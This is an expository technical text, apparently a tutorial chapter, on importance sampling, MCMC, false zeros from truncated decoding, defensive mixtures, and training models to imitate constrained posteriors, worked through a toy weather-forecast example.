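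In *Adaptive Importance Sampling to Accelerate Training of a Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Senécal and Bengio (2003) used the effective sample size to decide when to stop sampling. Their network predicted the next word from a vocabulary of 14,847, and each step of exact training required a calculation for every word. They instead estimated the result using words sampled from an n-gram model, which required much less computation. They kept sampling until the effective sample size passed a target, 50 in their main experiment, and switched to the exact calculation if this took too many samples.

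A fixed proposal worked at first, but as training changed the network, the number of draws needed grew exponentially. Senécal and Bengio therefore kept adjusting the n-gram model to follow the network, and the growth became almost linear. Their network took 26 hours to reach an accuracy that took 113 days with exact training. (By 2017, as Shi (2017), in *A Study on Neural Network Language Modeling*, points out, researchers had found simpler and more efficient ways to speed up training.)

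### How many draws are enough?

To say how many draws we need, we have to measure how far the proposal is from the posterior. The *KL divergence* does this:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all strings y, of P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y))

KL(P‖Q) is zero if the two distributions are the same, and positive otherwise. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that under fairly general conditions the number of draws needed is about exp(KL(P‖Q)). This holds both for estimates that use the weights directly, like Ẑ, and for estimates that divide by the total weight, like P̂.

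KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over strings drawn from the posterior. If most of these strings have a log ratio near the average, then Q gives each of them about exp(−KL) times its posterior probability. Together they have nearly all of the posterior probability, so Q produces one of them about once in every exp(KL) draws. With far fewer draws, we probably get none of them, and our estimate of Z is too low. The estimator is still unbiased, because a rare draw with an enormous weight makes the estimate far too high.

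The order of P and Q matters because we need to find the posterior's strings among the proposal's draws, not the reverse. In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, Sanz-Alonso (2016) derived minimum sample sizes from several measures of distance. KL divergence, which depends on the order, gave sharper bounds than total variation distance, which is symmetric.

Suppose we have a hard constraint and use the language model itself as the proposal. Every string that meets the constraint has P(y)/p(y) = 1/Z, so KL(P‖p) = ln(1/Z), and the number of draws needed is exp(ln(1/Z)) = 1/Z. Rejection sampling also needs 1/Z draws on average. The two methods do almost the same thing here, since the weights are 0 or 1 and we output one of the strings with weight 1. Importance sampling saves draws only if we have a better proposal than the language model.

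| Toy proposal | Weights | ESS per draw | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0 or 1 | 0.26 | 3.85 |
| Always writes "today" | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.76 |
| Posterior | 0.26 | 1 | 1 |

The figures in the last column mark where the estimate starts to work, and a precise estimate takes more draws. With four draws from the toy language model, there is a 30% chance that none ends in "today". The thresholds are also only rough. If ln(P(y)/Q(y)) typically differs from its average by s, the theorem puts the logarithm of the threshold within a few multiples of s of the KL divergence, so the threshold itself is known only to within a factor of e raised to a few multiples of s. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes this gap between the lower and upper bounds for rare events with a single necessary and sufficient condition.

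### Why long strings are expensive

Suppose the toy model writes a bulletin of ten independent forecasts, all of which have to end in "today", and we use the same proposal for each. The weight of a bulletin is a product of ten factors, each either 0.1 or 0.9, so ten sunny forecasts have 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) times the weight of ten rainy ones.

A typical bulletin has two sunny forecasts under the proposal and seven under the posterior. Bulletins with seven or more have 63% of the posterior probability, but they appear only about once in 1,160 draws from the proposal. With a few hundred draws, we would probably not see any. When one appears, its weight is of the same order as the combined weight of the thousand or so other bulletins.

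The KL divergence of the bulletin is ten times that of one forecast, so the number of draws is 1.76 to the power of ten, or about 290. Here s is about 3.2, so this estimate could be off by a factor of 25 in either direction, and the true requirement is evidently towards the upper end. With the language model as the proposal, we would need about 700,000 draws. For twenty forecasts, the better proposal needs about 80,000 draws and the language model needs about 500 billion. Even with the better proposal, the number of draws grows exponentially with the number of forecasts.

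The effective sample size gives a more pessimistic figure. For ten forecasts, it grows by only 0.40¹⁰ per draw, or about one for every 10,000 draws. It depends on the average squared weight, which a few very rare strings with very large weights can dominate. Chatterjee and Diaconis likewise note that sample sizes calculated from the variance are often much larger than necessary.

The same thing happens with ordinary text when each token adds a little to the mismatch between proposal and posterior. If each token adds 0.1 to the KL divergence on average, 100 tokens require about e¹⁰ (22,000) draws, and 200 tokens about e²⁰ (485 million).

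But importance sampling doesn't need many draws just because the sequence is long. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples amounts to flipping a fair coin 200 times and requiring exactly 100 heads. The proposal flips the coin freely until one side has come up 100 times, then fills the remaining flips with the other side. The threshold is only about 4.5 draws, and it grows with the square root of the length. The proposal fixes outcomes only near the end, so most of the flips add almost nothing to the mismatch.

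Rare features of the text also increase the computation needed. In Schofield's sample of 100,000 sentences, 69,167 of the 521,559 features never occurred. The estimated frequency of each was therefore zero, whatever its weight λ, and training, which raises λ to make a feature more common, kept raising it without limit. Training succeeded in about 30 seconds with a smaller set of 11,133 features, chosen to leave out rare ones. The resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 5.6% lower than the trigram model's. Schofield suggests that rare features may also explain why Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu reported an improvement of only 1% in 2001.

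### Telling whether M is large enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that their formula may be of little practical use, because computing KL(P‖Q) requires already knowing the posterior well. In practice we have to use the weights of the samples we have drawn to judge whether we have enough, and these weights can be misleading.

With ten draws from the toy proposal, there is an 11% chance that all ten are "Rain today". Every weight is then 0.1, and the effective sample size is 10, the maximum. But Ẑ is 0.1 instead of 0.26, and the approximate posterior gives "Sun today" a probability of zero. The effective sample size only measures how similar the weights in the sample are, so it can be high even when we have not drawn a string with a large weight.

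The estimate's variance, when calculated from the same draws, has this problem too. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that if we stop once the estimated variance falls below some tolerance, with high probability we stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance. The sample size needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large, so no such rule can be reliable. Their limit is about 10³⁰³ draws for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle. They also showed the flaw in a simulation where the proposal was 100 flips of a fair coin and the target was 100 flips of a coin with a 70% chance of heads. The estimated standard deviation was small even at sample sizes where the estimate was wrong.

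They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over many repetitions of the experiment. For ten toy draws, this average is 0.33, far above the 0.01 that they offer as a possible threshold. Repetition helps because most samples of ten contain a sunny forecast, whose large share reveals the problem. It also multiplies the computation, and it fails if no repetition finds the heavy string. If the proposal picks uniformly from a million strings and one of them has half the posterior probability, samples of a thousand would include that string in only about one repetition in a thousand.

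Chatterjee and Diaconis took up the subject because of a question from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth had estimated the number of paths that cross a 10 × 10 grid from corner to corner without visiting any point twice. He built random paths one step at a time and weighted them, much as we build strings one token at a time. His estimate, about 1.6 × 10²⁴, fluctuated wildly during sampling, but an exact count later showed it was surprisingly accurate. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's test on this problem, the largest weight's average share of the total was still above 0.2 after 1,000 paths. It began to get small at around 10,000 paths and was tiny by 100,000.

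### Revising one string: Markov chain Monte Carlo

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) targets the same distribution but repeatedly revises one string instead of weighting many. In the *Metropolis–Hastings* algorithm, each step proposes a replacement y′ for the current string y and accepts or rejects it. The acceptance probability depends on P(y′)/P(y), so Z cancels. In the simplest version, *independence Metropolis–Hastings*, every replacement comes from a fixed proposal distribution Q, and we accept it with probability w(y′)/w(y), or always if this ratio is above 1.

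With the toy proposal, we always accept a change from rain to sun, and accept a change from sun to rain one time in nine. In the long run, the current string is "Sun today" 69% of the time, as it should be. After ten draws, counting the starting string, the probability that it is "Sun today" is 0.67, which is closer to the truth than the 0.61 from importance sampling. However, the steps must run one after another, whereas we can draw all the strings for importance sampling in parallel, and the chain does not directly estimate Z.

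Comparisons of samplers on early language models gave mixed results. Chen and Rosenfeld compared several samplers for whole-sentence models in 1999, and Schofield reports that in the fuller 2001 account, independence Metropolis–Hastings was about as efficient as importance sampling. For neural language models, Shi reports that Bengio and Senécal tried both of these methods and ordinary Monte Carlo in 2003, and that only importance sampling worked well. Wang, Ou and Tan (2015), in *Trans-dimensional Random Fields for Language Modeling*, say earlier whole-sentence models performed poorly partly because simple versions of all these samplers work poorly on such complex distributions. Their own MCMC sampler changes the sentence length by at most one word and then redraws every word in turn. A speech recogniser using the resulting model made 9.1% fewer word errors than one using a 4-gram model.

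As Ou (2024) points out in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, MCMC also needs a proposal, but the proposal can be for a single word. In one method Ou describes, a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, suggests a new word for one position, and the sampler accepts or rejects it according to the score of the whole text. Such a sampler can take the last word of a forecast into account when choosing the first. It can also get stuck. If a constraint requires correct grammar, for example, the sampler can't change "The dog barks" to "The dogs bark" one word at a time, because it rejects both intermediate sentences, "The dogs barks" and "The dog bark", as ungrammatical.

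## The support condition and false zeros

The guarantees of importance sampling depend on the *support condition*, which requires p(y)φ(y) = 0 wherever Q(y) = 0. Q must therefore be able to produce every string that the posterior includes. It may also produce strings that the posterior excludes, because they get weight zero and only waste draws.

The same proposal can meet the condition for one requirement and break it for another. The toy proposal that always writes "today" meets the condition when forecasts have to end in "today". It breaks it under the soft classifier, which gives 0.1 to forecasts ending in "tomorrow". These forecasts have 24% of the resulting posterior, but the proposal can never produce them.

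The support condition comes from the derivation of importance sampling, which rewrites an average over one distribution as an average over another. This rewriting divides by the proposal's probability, so it works only where that probability is positive. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, takes the derivation from Hammersley and Handscomb's 1964 book on Monte Carlo methods. Xefteri and colleagues state the condition for language models in a footnote. They call a string that the posterior includes but the proposal can't produce a *false zero*, and warn that taking more samples never fixes it.

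### What the estimates converge to

Let S be the support of Q, the set of strings it can produce. Every draw is in S, so the expected weight is

E[w(y)] = the sum, over strings y in S, of Q(y) · p(y)φ(y)/Q(y)

= the sum, over strings y in S, of p(y)φ(y) = Z − D

Here D is the *missing mass*, the sum of p(y)φ(y) over the strings that Q can't produce. Owen (2018) gives the same argument in *Monte Carlo* as an integral over the proposal's support. By the law of large numbers, Ẑ converges to Z − D. It is also an unbiased estimate of Z − D, so on average it underestimates Z by D.

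The approximate posterior P̂ is also wrong. No particle ever equals a missing string, so P̂ gives each missing string probability zero, however large M is. The missing probability is spread over the strings in S. As M grows, P̂(y) for each y in S tends to p(y)φ(y)/(Z − D), which is too large by a factor of Z/(Z − D). The total variation distance between this limit and the true posterior is D/Z, the missing strings' share of the posterior. KL(P‖Q) is infinite, so the estimate exp(KL) for the number of draws needed is also infinite.

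A common software setting is enough to cause this. *Top-p sampling* keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to some threshold, discards the others and rescales. Suppose we apply it, with a threshold of 0.8, to the toy proposal that always writes "today". "Rain" reaches 0.8 alone, so the program discards "Sun". At the second word it has already forbidden "tomorrow", so "today" is the only candidate and survives. (If the program applied top-p first, only "tomorrow" would survive after "Rain". The constraint would then forbid that too, and no token would be left.)

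Every draw is now "Rain today", with Q(y) = 1 and weight 0.08. The estimate of Z is therefore 0.08 instead of 0.26, however many strings we draw. The estimated posterior probability of "Sun today" is 0% instead of 69%, and that of "Rain today" is 100% instead of 31%.

Nothing in the weights indicates a problem. They are all equal, as they would be if Q were the posterior, so the effective sample size is M and the estimated variance is zero.

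### Estimating one average

A weaker support condition is enough if we only want the average of a single function f over the language model's strings. *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) requires only that Q(y) > 0 wherever p(y)|f(y)| > 0. Strings where f is zero contribute nothing to the average, so the proposal Q can give them zero probability.

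For example, let f be 1 for "Rain today" and 0 for the other forecasts. The average of f is then the language model's probability of "Rain today". The truncated proposal estimates this probability exactly, since every weight is 0.08. It is also the best possible proposal for this f, because Re and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when Q(y) is proportional to p(y)|f(y)|.

But the *posterior* probability of "Rain today" is this number divided by Z. Z is the average of φ, which is also positive for "Sun today", so the truncated proposal doesn't meet the support condition for the denominator. The resulting estimate is 0.08/0.08 = 1, but the correct answer is 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31. Owen notes that for any estimate that divides by the total weight, Q must cover the whole target distribution, even where f is zero.

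A proposal designed for estimating one average can be bad for estimating another, even if it has no zeros. Hesterberg considers a standard normal variable, which exceeds 2.326 with probability 1%. Moving the centre of the proposal from 0 to 2.326 reduces the variance of the estimate of that probability by a factor of 37, but increases the variance of the estimate of the mean by a factor of 1,433.

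### Where zeros come from

A language model computes a score s for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(s) by the sum of them all. Since exp(s) is positive for any finite score, every token has a positive probability in exact arithmetic, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. This includes EOS, the end-of-sequence token, so every finite string also has a positive probability. An untruncated language model with the same vocabulary as the prior is therefore a valid proposal for any likelihood.

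Changing the *temperature*, the constant that divides all the scores before the softmax, doesn't create zeros either. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, but it can't bring back a token that the program has already discarded, so the order matters. At a temperature of 2, "Rain" and "Sun" have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If we apply top-p after this change, "Rain" alone no longer reaches the threshold of 0.8, so top-p keeps "Sun".

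**Cut-offs.** *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) also describes two rules based on a minimum probability. *ε-sampling* keeps every token above a fixed probability, and *min-p sampling* keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. In the toy model, top-k with k = 1 discards "Sun", while ε-sampling with a minimum of 0.1 keeps it.

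Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often such rules discard the token that a human writer chose, using five open models on fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports. Top-k discarded 18% of these tokens with k = 10 and 8% with k = 50. Top-p discarded 8% with a threshold of 0.9 and about 4% with 0.95. In a separate comparison, ε-sampling with a minimum probability of 0.0003 discarded 4.2%, against 8.8% for top-p at 0.9.

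If a truncation rule discards any token in a string, the sampler can't produce that string. If a rule discarded 8% of tokens independently, only 0.92²⁰, or 19%, of 20-token sentences would survive. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that the exclusions can depend on each other, so this calculation doesn't give the true figure. Top-p does guarantee a minimum. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps at least 90% of the probability at each step, so at least 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the prior probability is still reachable after 20 steps.

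A cut-off can keep most of the prior and still lose most of the posterior. In the toy example, it keeps 80% of the prior probability at the first word but loses 69% of the posterior, because the requirement favours the word that the cut-off discards.

A cut-off can also be active even if no one chose it. Garcés Arias and colleagues left their software library's default settings on when they generated text for their main experiments, and they note that the total truncation could be stricter than the setting under test. Someone who changes only the temperature may still be using a top-k or top-p value from a configuration file.

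Local masking forbids next tokens that would break a constraint. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as forbidding a token only when no valid string of any length begins that way, so it removes no valid strings from the support. A cruder mask can remove some. In the paper's example, JSON output must begin with an opening brace or an opening square bracket. If a programmer allowed only the brace, every list would become a false zero, because lists begin with the bracket.

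Programs usually stop a model after a maximum number of tokens. A model under local masking may keep opening braces and reach the limit before closing them. The resulting string is invalid, so it gets weight zero and only wastes a draw. Dang and colleagues prevent this by also forbidding tokens that leave too little room for a valid ending. Their method can't produce valid strings longer than the limit, but this causes no false zeros because they define the target as the valid strings that fit within it. If we wanted the posterior over valid strings of all lengths, D would be the posterior mass of the valid strings longer than the limit.

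Some length limits are harmless however the target is defined. Xefteri and colleagues end each sentence when it has as many words as the user's syntax tree, and a sentence of any other length couldn't have that tree.

**Vocabularies.** A proposal that chooses words from a fixed list can't produce a string containing any other word. A small proposal model trained on a limited collection of texts can have this problem unless it reserves a little probability for unseen words. Xefteri and colleagues report that a proposal with a restricted vocabulary produced repetitive output.

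Tokenisation can cause false zeros because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. If the vocabulary contains "today", "to" and "day", the language model gives some probability to "today" as one token and some to "to" followed by "day". Suppose the two-token version accounts for 0.009 of the 0.18 probability of "Sun today". A proposal that always uses the single token then misses 0.009 of Z. Both versions produce the same text, but p and Q are distributions over strings of tokens, so the two-token string is a false zero.

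Rounding can turn very small probabilities into zero because computers store numbers with limited precision. The smallest positive number in half precision, a 16-bit format, is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a token with a probability of one in a billion becomes impossible if the program stores its probability in this format. The missing mass is usually negligible, but it can matter when a requirement strongly favours such tokens.

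### Truncating the prior as well

The support condition depends on the target as well as on Q, so we can also satisfy it by changing the target. Xefteri and colleagues note that we can apply top-p to the prior itself. Every string that the cut-off discards then has prior probability zero, so a proposal with the same cut-off has no false zeros.

Suppose we remove "Sun" from the toy prior and keep the second word's probabilities the same. The new prior gives 0.1 to "Rain today" and 0.9 to "Rain tomorrow". If forecasts have to end in "today", Z is 0.1 and "Rain today" has 100% of the posterior. The truncated proposal from earlier still produces the same strings, but it now matches the posterior exactly because the target no longer includes sunny forecasts.

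This is reasonable if we think the discarded tokens are mostly errors of the language model. But the cut-off doesn't depend on the requirement, so it can remove every output that meets it. If we apply top-p at 0.8 to both words of the toy prior, only "Rain tomorrow" remains. Z is then zero, so there is no posterior to sample from.

DeepSeek uses the same repair in reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). The model generates a large batch of answers, and training then updates it several times on that batch. After the first update, the model's probabilities for those answers have changed. The training formula therefore includes an importance ratio for each token: the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when it was sampled.

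Top-p and top-k sampling exclude tokens to which the updated model still gives probability. DeepSeek reports that this mismatch destabilises training. Its software stores the list of tokens kept at each step and restricts the updated model to the same list when it computes the importance ratio, so both distributions have the same support.

### When the recorded probabilities are wrong

The weight formula needs the probability with which the software drew each token. If the software records different probabilities, the weights are wrong even when the support condition holds. Suppose the toy proposal actually writes "Rain" 75% of the time but records a probability of 0.8. It always writes "today", so the recorded weights are 0.1 and 0.9 as before. Ẑ then converges to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 instead of 0.26.

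Small errors multiply over a long text. If the recorded probability of each token is 1% too low, the weight of a 100-token string is too high by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. If the error were the same for every string, it would cancel when we divide by the total weight, but Ẑ would still be wrong.

An unreported cut-off causes both problems. Suppose a service applies top-p at 0.8 but reports the probabilities from before the cut-off. Every draw in the toy example is then "Rain today", with a reported probability of 0.8 and a weight of 0.1, so the estimate of Z is 0.1. Correctly recorded probabilities would give 0.08. Both values differ from the true Z.

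DeepSeek describes such mismatches between its fast text-generation software and its training software. Because the two can differ in detail, DeepSeek measures the difference between the old and updated models using the probabilities that the generation software returns. Its models also send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the two programs can choose different experts for identical text. DeepSeek records the experts chosen during generation and uses the same ones in training, which it found crucial for stability.

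### Reachable but rare

A string can be absent from a sample without being a false zero. If a set of strings has total probability ε under the proposal, M draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^M. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* calls this "effective absence" when M is much smaller than 1/ε. For ε = 0.001, 100 draws all miss the set about 90% of the time.

In a single run, this looks the same as a false zero, but unlike a false zero, it becomes less likely as M grows. With 10,000 draws and ε = 0.001, the probability of missing the set falls to about 1 in 22,000. When one of its strings appears, it gets a weight large enough to offset the runs in which it was absent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) says that a proposal "under-covers" a string when it gives the string too little probability compared with the original model, which makes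 the weight unusually large.

We can tell a false zero from a rare string by computing Q(y), which is zero for a false zero and small but positive for a rare string. But we need to have the string first, and we are unlikely to get it by sampling from the proposal.

### Detecting missing support

The usual diagnostics use only the strings that the proposal produced. Hesterberg recommends checking that the average weight is close to 1, that the effective sample size is reasonably large, and that a few terms don't dominate the estimated variance. The truncated toy proposal passes the last two checks perfectly. The first check works only if the target distribution is already normalised, and here the weights average to Z, which we don't know.

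Agarwal, Vats and Elvira (2021), in *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling*, propose to stop sampling once the overall variability of the estimate is relatively small. The truncated toy proposal always produces the same string with the same weight, so its estimates don't vary and a rule based on variability would not require more draws.

These diagnostics do detect problems when the sample contains a heavy draw. Owen simulates a software project with ten tasks of random duration and estimates the small probability that it takes more than 70 days. A proposal that made every task four times as long gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 draws, and one draw had 43% of the weight. Owen therefore lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and used 200,000 draws, which gave an effective sample size of about 7,470. If the first proposal had been unable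 to produce the heavy draw, its effective sample size would have been higher.

To find support that the proposal is missing, we can draw strings from the language model, because its distribution has no false zeros. The average of φ over these draws is an independent estimate of Z. In 100 toy forecasts from the language model, we expect 26 to end in "today", with a standard error of 4.4. If the truncated proposal's estimate of 0.08 were right, we would expect only 8. The gap is about four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

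A low Ẑ could also come from strings that are reachable but rare. We can check by computing Q(y) for the language model's forecasts that end in "today", because a single valid string with Q(y) = 0 proves that the condition fails. On average, 69% of these forecasts are "Sun today", for which Q(y) is zero. If we check ten, the chance that all of them are "Rain today" and we miss the problem is about 1 in 130,000.

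Agreement between the two estimates of Z is weaker evidence, because with 100 draws from the language model, a missing mass below about 0.09 would be within two standard errors.

This check takes little compute in the toy example because Z is 0.26. When Z is small, we can instead test strings from other sources, such as examples written by people or the output of a different sampler. For each string, we compute p(y), φ(y) and Q(y), which takes far less compute than finding the string by chance. We can prove this way that the proposal has false zeros, but we can't measure how much of the posterior it misses.

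### Mixing in the prior

We can restore the missing support by sometimes drawing from the language model itself. Let λ be the fraction of draws that come from the prior. The new proposal is

Q′(y) = λp(y) + (1 − λ)Q(y)

Q′(y) is at least λp(y), so it is positive for every string with positive prior probability. The weight p(y)φ(y)/Q′(y) is then at most φ(y)/λ, or 10φ(y) when λ = 0.1. This holds however long the string is. (If we mixed the two distributions separately at every token, the factor of 10 would apply to each token, and the bound would grow exponentially with length.)

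Hesterberg calls this a *defensive mixture*. In its original form, a fraction λ of the draws comes from the target distribution, so the weights are at most 1/λ. We can't draw from the posterior, so we use the prior instead.

In the toy example with λ = 0.1, "Rain today" has probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.908 and weight 0.088. "Sun today" has probability 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 and weight 10. The expected weight is 0.908 × 0.088 + 0.018 × 10 = 0.26, so Ẑ is unbiased again.

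We have to divide by Q′(y) for every string, whichever distribution it came from. If we instead divided by the probability under the distribution that produced the string, 90% of the draws would have an expected weight of 0.08 and the other 10% would have an expected weight of 0.26. The average would be 0.098, because the truncated proposal would still be missing "Sun today".

The guarantee holds again, but the estimates are poor. "Sun today" appears in fewer than one in fifty draws, so 70% of runs of 20 draws don't contain it, and in those runs its estimate is still zero. When it appears, its weight is more than 100 times that of "Rain today", and in the long run the effective sample size is about 4% of M.

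| Share of draws from the prior | "Sun today" per draw | Absent from 20 draws | Long-run ESS per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 1 (misleading) |
| 10% | 0.018 | 70% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 15% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.18 | 2% | 0.26 |

The effective sample size falls sharply as soon as the proposal can produce the missing string. At a share of 0.1%, it would be about 0.0004 per draw. The low figure is the accurate measure of how badly the truncated proposal matches the posterior.

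Hesterberg generally uses λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and advises larger values when the other part of the mixture is a poor match or when the estimate divides by the total weight. Both conditions apply here. Hesterberg also recommends fixing the number of draws from each part instead of choosing a part at random for each draw. Taking exactly 2 of the 20 toy draws from the prior lowers the chance of missing "Sun today" from 70% to 67%.

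*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses this trade-off for continuous variables and proposals learned from data. It mixes the learned proposal with a fixed distribution that is positive everywhere. The variance bound has two terms. The first is a measure of the learned proposal's error, divided by the fixed distribution's share of the mixture, δ, so a small share magnifies the error. The second is δ/(1 − δ), which grows with the share as the benefit of learning is lost. The more accurate the learned proposal is, the smaller δ can be.

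Mixing works well when the other part of the proposal is good. Hesterberg used it to help an electricity company decide how much oil to store. The probability of a shortage was about 0.3%, so he took half of the draws from the ordinary simulation and half from one that made shortages more likely. This mixture was about 25 times as efficient as the ordinary simulation alone for estimating the average cost of shortages, and a more elaborate mixture was more than 200 times as efficient.

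In the toy example, the truncated proposal produces only a string that the prior can also produce, so it helps very little. The best mixture takes about 90% of its draws from the prior and has an effective sample size of 0.29 per draw, against 0.26 for the prior alone. Removing the cut-off helps more: the proposal that always writes "today" then has an effective sample size of 0.40 per draw. If the software doesn't allow that, the prior can supply the missing strings, but only at a rate proportional to their prior probability. For a hard constraint with a missing mass of one in a million, a mixture with λ = 0.1 produces a missing string about once in ten million draws.

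## Training a model to imitate the posterior, 2019 to 2026

Weighting or rejecting a language model's draws takes extra computation for every output. We can instead train a second model whose ordinary token-by-token output approximately follows the posterior. Statisticians call this *amortised inference*, because the computation used for training is spread over all later outputs. The hardness results of Lin, Jaech and colleagues rule out a compact network that matches every posterior exactly, so the trained model will usually have some error.

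In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) trained in two stages. They first fitted an unnormalised target, an existing model multiplied by a potential, and then trained a network to approximate it. They tested this with small recurrent networks on strings of 30 random bits that all contained a fixed pattern. With 500 example strings, the final network produced the pattern about 280 times as often, on average, as a network trained on the examples alone. With 20,000 examples, the second stage made almost no difference. An earlier companion paper, *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning* (2019), used samples from the target in the second stage, but such samples are rarely available. The newer method needed only samples from a proposal.

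### A target defined by averages

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied the recipe to GPT-2, a pretrained transformer. The user lists features and the average each should have over all outputs. For example, every text should be about sport (an average of 1) and half should mention a female character (0.5). The target is the distribution with these averages that has the smallest KL divergence from the language model. It is a whole-sentence model built on the language model, with a weight λ for each feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues took the averages from real text to make the model more accurate, whereas Khalifa and colleagues let the user ask for averages that real text doesn't have. If every requirement is a yes-or-no feature with an average of 1, the target is the posterior under a hard constraint.

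With a single yes-or-no feature, we can solve for λ directly, because e^λ multiplies the odds of the feature. That is why e^λ = 9 raised the share of toy forecasts ending in "today" from 26% to 76%. With several features, Khalifa and colleagues draw one large set of strings from the language model, estimate each feature's average with self-normalised weights, and adjust the λs until the averages match their targets.

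The second stage minimises KL(P‖π), where π is the network in training. Only one part of this divergence depends on the network, and its gradient is

−E_P[∇ ln π(y)] = −E_Q[(P(y)/Q(y)) ∇ ln π(y)]

Here ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's parameters. Estimating the left side directly requires samples from the posterior, which the right side replaces with weighted draws from a proposal Q. Each training step draws a string from Q and makes it more probable under π, with the size of the update scaled by the string's importance weight. Z only rescales the step size, so we can leave it out. In 100 toy forecasts from the language model, about 26 end in "today" and have weight 9, while the other 74 have weight 1. The forecasts ending in "today" therefore account for 234/308, or 76%, of the total weight.

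The proposal Q starts as the language model. Whenever the network being trained gets closer to the target than Q is, it replaces Q. The support condition applies here too, since the network can't learn about strings that Q never produces.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. Women were the subject of 7.4% of its outputs. The researchers set a target of 50%, which requires e^λ ≈ 12.5, and the trained network reached about 36%. When they instead required all the biographies to be about scientists and half to be about women, the share about scientists rose from 1.2% to 74.7% and the share about women from 7.4% to 28.8%. The target distribution matched the requested percentages to within a small tolerance, so most of the shortfall comes from the second stage.

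### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Most people who fine-tune language models on a reward use reinforcement learning, which trains the network to maximise the average reward of its outputs. To keep the text close to ordinary language, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖p)

Korbak and colleagues stress that this is posterior inference. To see why, write r(y) as β ln exp(r(y)/β) and write out the KL divergence:

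J(π) = β · E_π[ln(p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y))]

= β · E_π[ln(Z · P(y) / π(y))]

= β ln Z − β · KL(π‖P)

where P(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero if π equals P and negative otherwise, so P is the unique optimum. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means approximating a posterior whose likelihood is exp(r/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof with β kept in, and notes that it is the same argument that justifies *variational inference*, the general method of fitting a simple distribution to a complicated posterior.

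In the first section's toy example, with a reward of 1 for "today" and 0 for "tomorrow", and with β = 1/ln 9, the optimum is the soft posterior.

| Distribution | Average reward | KL from the prior | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Always "Sun today" | 1 | 1.71 | 0.22 |
| Hard posterior | 1 | 1.35 | 0.39 |
| Soft posterior | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Without the penalty, "Sun today" every time would be as good as anything. With it, that solution does worse than no training at all.

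The soft posterior still ends 24% of forecasts in "tomorrow". To get this down to 1% with the same reward, we would have to reduce β to about 0.18. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, use a reward of 0 for correct outputs and minus infinity for the rest. Then exp(r/β) is 1 or 0 whatever β is, and the target is exactly the hard posterior. (Under the penalised objective itself, though, a network that could still write a single wrong answer would score minus infinity.)

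The result describes the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that using an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account doesn't explain why average reward in experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model.

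### Is a reward a likelihood?

Of the texts to which a calibrated classifier gives a probability of 0.9, 90% have the attribute. A reward can't be interpreted this way. It usually comes from a network trained on people's choices between pairs of texts, and in two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of pairs. Also, exp(r/β) can be greater than 1, so it isn't always a valid probability. Korbak and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that rewards are never positive.

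The blog post *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* gives a more general reply. If the potential has a maximum M, we can divide the potential by M and treat the result as the acceptance probability of an imaginary rejection sampler. In the toy example, M is 9, so the sampler keeps every forecast that ends in "today" and one in nine of the others. The kept forecasts follow the soft posterior. We don't need to know M, because it cancels when we normalise. For the same reason, as Cohen and colleagues point out, adding a constant to every reward does not change the posterior.

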